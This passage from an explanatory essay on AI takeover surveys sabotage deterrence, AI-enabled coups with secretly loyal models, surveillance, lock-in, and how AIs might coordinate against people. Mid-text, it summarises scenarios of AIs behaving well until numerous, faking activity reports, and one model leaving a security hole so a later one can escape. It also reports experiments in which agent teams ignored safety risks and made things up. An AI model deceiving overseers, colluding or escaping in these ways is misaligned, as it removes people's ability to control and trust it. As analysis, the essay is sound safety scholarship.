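Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. A government can see a nuclear attack, but it may not know when a rival's software has become dangerous, and governments may not agree on how much progress is too much. If progress were sudden, a government might learn of the danger only after the leader could defend itself. Sabotage might only delay the leader, because its researchers would still know how to rebuild the model and could spread the work over many sites. An open attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so a government might not carry out its threat. A state that expected to fall behind would also have a reason to attack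 early.

Large AI data centres use so much power that they are much easier to find than Soviet atomic plants were in the 1940s. But a rival can't tell from a data centre's size what kind of model is running inside.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose nearly the opposite. They think a race is dangerous partly because states expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the Cold War, they want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that an attack would achieve little and rivals would have less reason to try one. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to remain vulnerable to preserve deterrence, so a government could not fully follow both plans.

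The American think tank CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. If governments followed such advice, a leader in AI would have to withstand both sabotage and theft to keep its lead.

Sabotage is a better response to a secret crash programme than to the slow economic route that Davidson describes. A country that outgrew the others through trade and investment would break no international rule, and its rivals would be getting richer too. Even if the rivals could see their share of world output shrinking every year, there might be no single moment when an attack seemed worth the risk.

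## Would AI escape the limits on human rulers, or would many AIs check one another?

A loyal AI could free a ruler from much of the dependence on other people that limited earlier rulers. Machines would not necessarily refuse an order out of conscience, and a model could keep its goals for longer than any human heir would live. Rival AIs might still stop any one AI from dominating, as rival states stopped Napoleon. But that competition would protect people only if enough of the AIs stayed on their side.

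### Subordinates who refuse or defect

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow but failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Every ruler so far has depended on people who could also refuse orders.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until they could put that person in power. Or a small group could take power by using AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

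If AI models were secretly loyal to plotters, the plotters could avoid the most dangerous part of a coup, which is recruiting officers. In an ordinary coup, they have to approach officers one at a time, and any officer might report the plot. If a developer hid a loyalty in one model, every copy would have it, and the model might pass it on when it helped to train the next one. The plot could work even if only part of the army used the model, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside.

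AI could also make coups harder. Whether an officer refuses an illegal order depends on his or her courage, but developers could train every military AI to refuse such orders and test beforehand whether it does. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties. The rules would help only if people planning a coup couldn't secretly change them, and a president or a company's chief executive might be well placed to make such changes.

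Relying on AI also creates a danger that earlier rulers did not face. A general who defected took at most his own troops with him. If a ruler put one model in charge of the whole army and it were misaligned, every unit could change sides at once. People who try to seize power with AI may therefore make an AI takeover more likely, because they have to give the AI great power and remove the people who might restrain it.

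Even if an AI acting for itself had loyal copies, it would still need people for physical work until robots could replace them. Those people could change their minds about helping once they understood whom they were working for.

### Supervising distant territory

Rulers used to lose control of distant provinces partly because news travelled slowly. The telegraph solved most of that problem, but watching people still took a large staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, and even more informants, for a population of about 16 million. A world police force with the same ratio of employees to population would need around 45 million employees.

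AI that could read messages, listen to calls and watch cameras might do most of this work. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI could help a dictator find resistance movements before they became a threat. The profile adds that new technology could also make it easier for resisters to share information.

But all that surveillance didn't save the East German government. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire on them. Better information about opponents is of little use to a ruler if nobody will act on it. Cheap surveillance would therefore be most dangerous if whoever controlled it also had robots or AI-controlled weapons to enforce orders.

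### Succession and lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan has studied why totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of their citizens' lives, have not lasted. In extracts from his work in Econlib (2005), he notes that Nazi Germany fell to military defeat, but the Soviet Union and China each changed after a leader died. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

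Caplan thinks such a state could last if each generation of leaders believed in the system as the one before did. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. Leaders who see how other people live may stop believing in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he took power, fits this account well. China fits it less well, because many senior officials have sent their children to Western universities and the Communist Party still rules, though over a much less totalitarian country than Mao's.

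If one totalitarian government ruled the whole world, this dilemma would disappear, because there would be no freer country to fall behind or learn from. Caplan therefore worries most about movement towards world government and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

AI might be such a technology. According to 80,000 Hours, a dictator could put an AI in charge of the country's armed forces, surveillance and cybersecurity, and instruct it to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. Longtermist writers call the result lock-in, meaning that one set of values controls a society for so long that later generations cannot realistically change it.

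Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how long this could last in *AGI and Lock-in*. They conclude that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Part of their argument concerns the storage of information. A computer can keep several copies of a file and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each of three copies has a chance *p* of an error at a given point between checks, the majority is wrong there with probability

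3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million, and adding copies lowers it further. No royal family or ruling party has had anything comparable.

Even a perfectly stored instruction can be unclear in a situation its author never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors answer that the institution could store a whole AI that understands the goals, and restart the original version whenever it needed a judgement on a hard case. It could also compare its current systems with the original to see whether their values had drifted.

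Their argument assumes that people know how to give an AI the goals they want, and that the institution can already defend itself against everyone else. It therefore explains how global dominance could last, but gives no reason to expect anyone to achieve it.

Published estimates of the overall risk are little more than guesses. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He was not thinking mainly of AI, which he doubted was a greater threat to his readers' lives than air travel. 80,000 Hours takes AI much more seriously, but it puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

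An AI that ruled for itself would not grow old, but it would still have a succession problem. Someone could eventually build a more capable model, which might have different goals. If the ruling AI built its own successor, it would have to solve the alignment problem that its human developers had failed to solve. If it chose not to build one, it would have to stop everyone else from doing so.

| Limit | Human ruler with AI | AI acting for itself |
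|---|---|---|
| Subordinates who defect | Mostly removed if the AI is loyal, much worse if it is not | Possibly removed among copies, but not among human helpers |
| Supervising territory | Much cheaper, but someone must enforce orders | Much cheaper once it controls robots |
| Succession | The ruler dies, but an AI could carry on | No natural death, but a successor model may have other goals |

### How rivals divide the chance of winning

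An AI that escaped all these limits could still face other AIs as capable as itself. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some AI takes over, and 20 contenders are equally likely to be the one. Each then has a chance of

10% / 20 = 0.5%.

Now suppose the 20 contenders form four equal blocs, and the AIs in each bloc want the same thing. Each bloc has a 2.5 percent chance, so an AI that cares only about its bloc's aim is now five times as likely to get what it wants.

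An alliance between AIs with different aims is less attractive. If five of them agree to divide the world equally, and together have a 2.5 percent chance of winning, each can expect 2.5 percent × 1/5 = 0.5 percent of the world, the same as if it acted alone. An AI that values every extra share of the world equally gains nothing by joining, unless the alliance raises the chance of winning above 2.5 percent. But an AI that values a fifth of the world almost as much as all of it should prefer the alliance, because it is five times as likely to get something.

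The risk to humans is 10 percent in each of these cases. Dividing it among more AIs lowers each one's chance of winning, but people lose control whichever one wins.

More contenders could raise or lower the total risk, though. An AI with a 0.5 percent chance of success has less reason to try, and its rivals may help stop it if it does. But each additional AI could also make an attempt. If 20 AIs each had an independent 2 percent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 33 percent. Adding contenders therefore makes people safer only if the AIs restrain one another enough to outweigh the extra attempts.

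### When copies count as one actor

The number of contenders depends on whether copies of one model count separately. Carlsmith suggests that it is simplest to count each running copy as a separate AI, but he cares more about how easily the copies can coordinate, whether they want to, and whether they are likely to be misaligned together.

Copies of an AI act most like one actor if they all want the same outcome for the world and can communicate freely. Each copy would then care little about which of them does what, and would probably be willing to let its developers shut it down if that helped the others. If the developers monitor or block their messages, copies with the same aims may still predict what the others will do, but they will find it much harder to plan anything complicated.

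Copies may also be selfish. Carlsmith compares this to cloning a psychopath who cares only about himself. The clones would be rivals despite their identical characters, because each would want power for himself. Matthew Barnett, who also questioned Kokotajlo's use of the conquistadors, thinks AIs could easily turn out like this. He adds that companies will adapt each model for different uses, so even AIs that began as copies may come to want different things.

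Even copies of an AI that share a goal can fail to work together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents on eight jobs that they could finish only by spreading their requests across the available resources. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. Groups running on a model called Sol finished an average of 5.12 jobs with a shared number and 7.25 with different numbers. Nine of the 24 groups with different numbers finished all eight jobs, while no group did with a shared number.

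Agents that reason the same way from the same information tend to make the same choice, which makes it harder for them to divide up work. But a slight difference between them was enough to remove most of the problem, so this tendency would probably not hold back a determined group of copies for long.

### Would AIs unite against people?

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power among many companies and governments with powerful AI is a reasonable answer to some fears about a single dangerous system. But he thinks this balance would not help if AIs as a group have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there are, and what resources they have, compared with people.

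He expects a great many, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. If developers build the first human-level AI around 2036, he estimates that the computers used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could keep people from shutting down their computers by behaving well until they were numerous, then using persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent property and servers for them. They might also fake their activity reports so that a company believed its machines were doing the company's work. They could build robots and weapons at a few safe sites.

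Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. His numbers make it plausible that such a group could win without being any cleverer than people. The balance-of-power objection is mainly that the group might not form in the first place, and his numbers do not show that it would.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines how AIs with different goals might make a deal to share power after a takeover. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips checking the code of another whose goal is to make staples, and finding a hidden promise to share the winnings. Carlsmith points out how much this would require with today's neural networks. The second AI would have to be able to rewrite itself to contain the promise, the first would have to be able to read it, and both would have to hide this from the people studying them.

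A deal between AIs built at different times is harder still. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 could leave a security hole in some code so that GPT-8 can later use it to escape. GPT-8 does not exist yet, so it can't promise anything, and once it has escaped it has no obvious reason to return the favour. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently good reasoners could cooperate anyway, because GPT-6 would help only if it predicted that GPT-8 would return the favour, and GPT-8 would understand this and do so. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but doubts that AIs only somewhat more capable than people could rely on it.

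He is more worried about AIs that would cooperate without a deal because their values are already similar. Models with similar designs and training data might have similar values, or at least values closer to each other's than to people's. GPT-6 could then help GPT-8 simply because it expected to like what GPT-8 would do. But different training might also make their values differ widely, perhaps more than human values do.

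Similar training can also make AIs more likely to be misaligned at the same time, even if they don't cooperate. Suppose four companies each have an AI with a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and a takeover can succeed only if all four are. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four are misaligned is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16 percent. If the companies use such similar methods that either all four AIs are misaligned or none is, the probability is 20 percent, and having four AIs offers little more protection than having one.

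Carlsmith calls a situation "global vulnerability" if people keep control only because AIs choose not to take it, because active efforts to restrict them succeed, or both. He thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage. But he expects that people will need other powerful AIs to help control the strongest one, by monitoring its work and improving computer security. If those AIs side with it, or independently stop obeying people, people could still lose control. Using many AIs as checks may therefore only replace dependence on one AI with dependence on several.

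People would have some help that could not join an AI rebellion. Carlsmith mentions AI tools that have no goals of their own, AIs whose goals are limited to their current task, and ordinary technology whose behaviour humans can verify. An AI does not need long-term plans to check code for hidden flaws, for example. Nobody knows whether such tools would be good enough to contain a much more capable AI.

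### Barnett's case for a peaceful outcome

Barnett thinks a violent takeover by a unified group of AIs is unlikely, at least while people are still widely seen as in charge. His first reason is that although wealth among people, power among states and revenue among firms are very unequally distributed, one actor rarely holds more than 80 percent of the total. He expects the same of AIs.

If AIs do get better at uniting, Barnett expects this to happen gradually, so people would see AI power concentrating and could respond before it went too far. Critics answer that people often see a problem coming and still fail to act, as with climate change.

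He also argues that AIs would usually do better by trading than by fighting. War destroys resources and might end in defeat, while an AI that worked within the law could become very rich. If humans were weak enough for AIs to beat easily, they would also pose little threat, so AIs would gain little by fighting them.

This reasoning is weakest for an AI with very large ambitions. If its goal were to use most of the sun's energy, losing 50 years to a war on Earth might matter little. Humans could also be a threat despite their weakness, because they might build another AI with different goals.

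Another objection is that misaligned AIs might expect their advantage to be temporary, since people with AI help could soon learn to build more obedient replacements. They would then have to act quickly or not at all. Barnett replies that this assumes the misaligned AIs would form one side. But he doubts this, and expects shifting coalitions that include both people and AIs. He accepts that it would be hard to hand over a lot of power peacefully within a few years. For example, if AIs came to own nearly all the world's capital but could not vote, governments might tax it away and give the AIs a shared grievance. He thinks giving AIs legal rights would make a revolt less likely.

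Barnett puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and thinks it could be a good deal higher in the very long run. He goes as high as 10 percent because revolutions have happened, and he considers them a reasonable reference class for an AI takeover.

His base rate and Karnofsky's argument do not really conflict, because AIs together could hold nearly all the power even if no single AI held most of it. He and Karnofsky disagree about whether people and AIs would end up on opposite sides. Past distributions of power cannot settle that question, because they were all among humans.

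### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Some recent experiments test whether AI agents work well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

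Teams usually made less safe choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. But stronger models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task.

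Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, and fewer agents tested whether the whole program was safe. Agents that noticed a danger more often ignored it or treated it as another agent's job. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

Agents that serve different people also cooperate poorly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent acted for one user with a single coordinator that acted for everyone. The teams did worse in every setting, even when their agents could talk to each other. In a test of personal assistants, the coordinator fulfilled a user's request about twice as often as the team did. Agents in teams stalled, undid each other's actions and made things up.

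These results are very weak evidence about takeover. Srinivasan's agents had no hidden aims or conflicting goals, and those in *Worse Together* disagreed only because their users did. Neither experiment gave agents a chance to gain lasting power by working together against people. A 2025 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Srinivasan and colleagues describe, is slightly more relevant. It showed that someone could combine two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither could do reliably by itself. But a person organised the work, so it is evidence about misuse.

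A takeover by many AIs would need a lot of coordination, so poor teamwork would make one harder. But poor teamwork would also hamper the AIs that people rely on to prevent a takeover. If each of several AI monitors leaves a problem for the others to report, having more monitors may add little safety.

The agents' failures may also be easy to fix. Srinivasan and colleagues brought teams back to the level of single agents by putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. A group of AIs planning a takeover could presumably appoint a leader and share a plan too.
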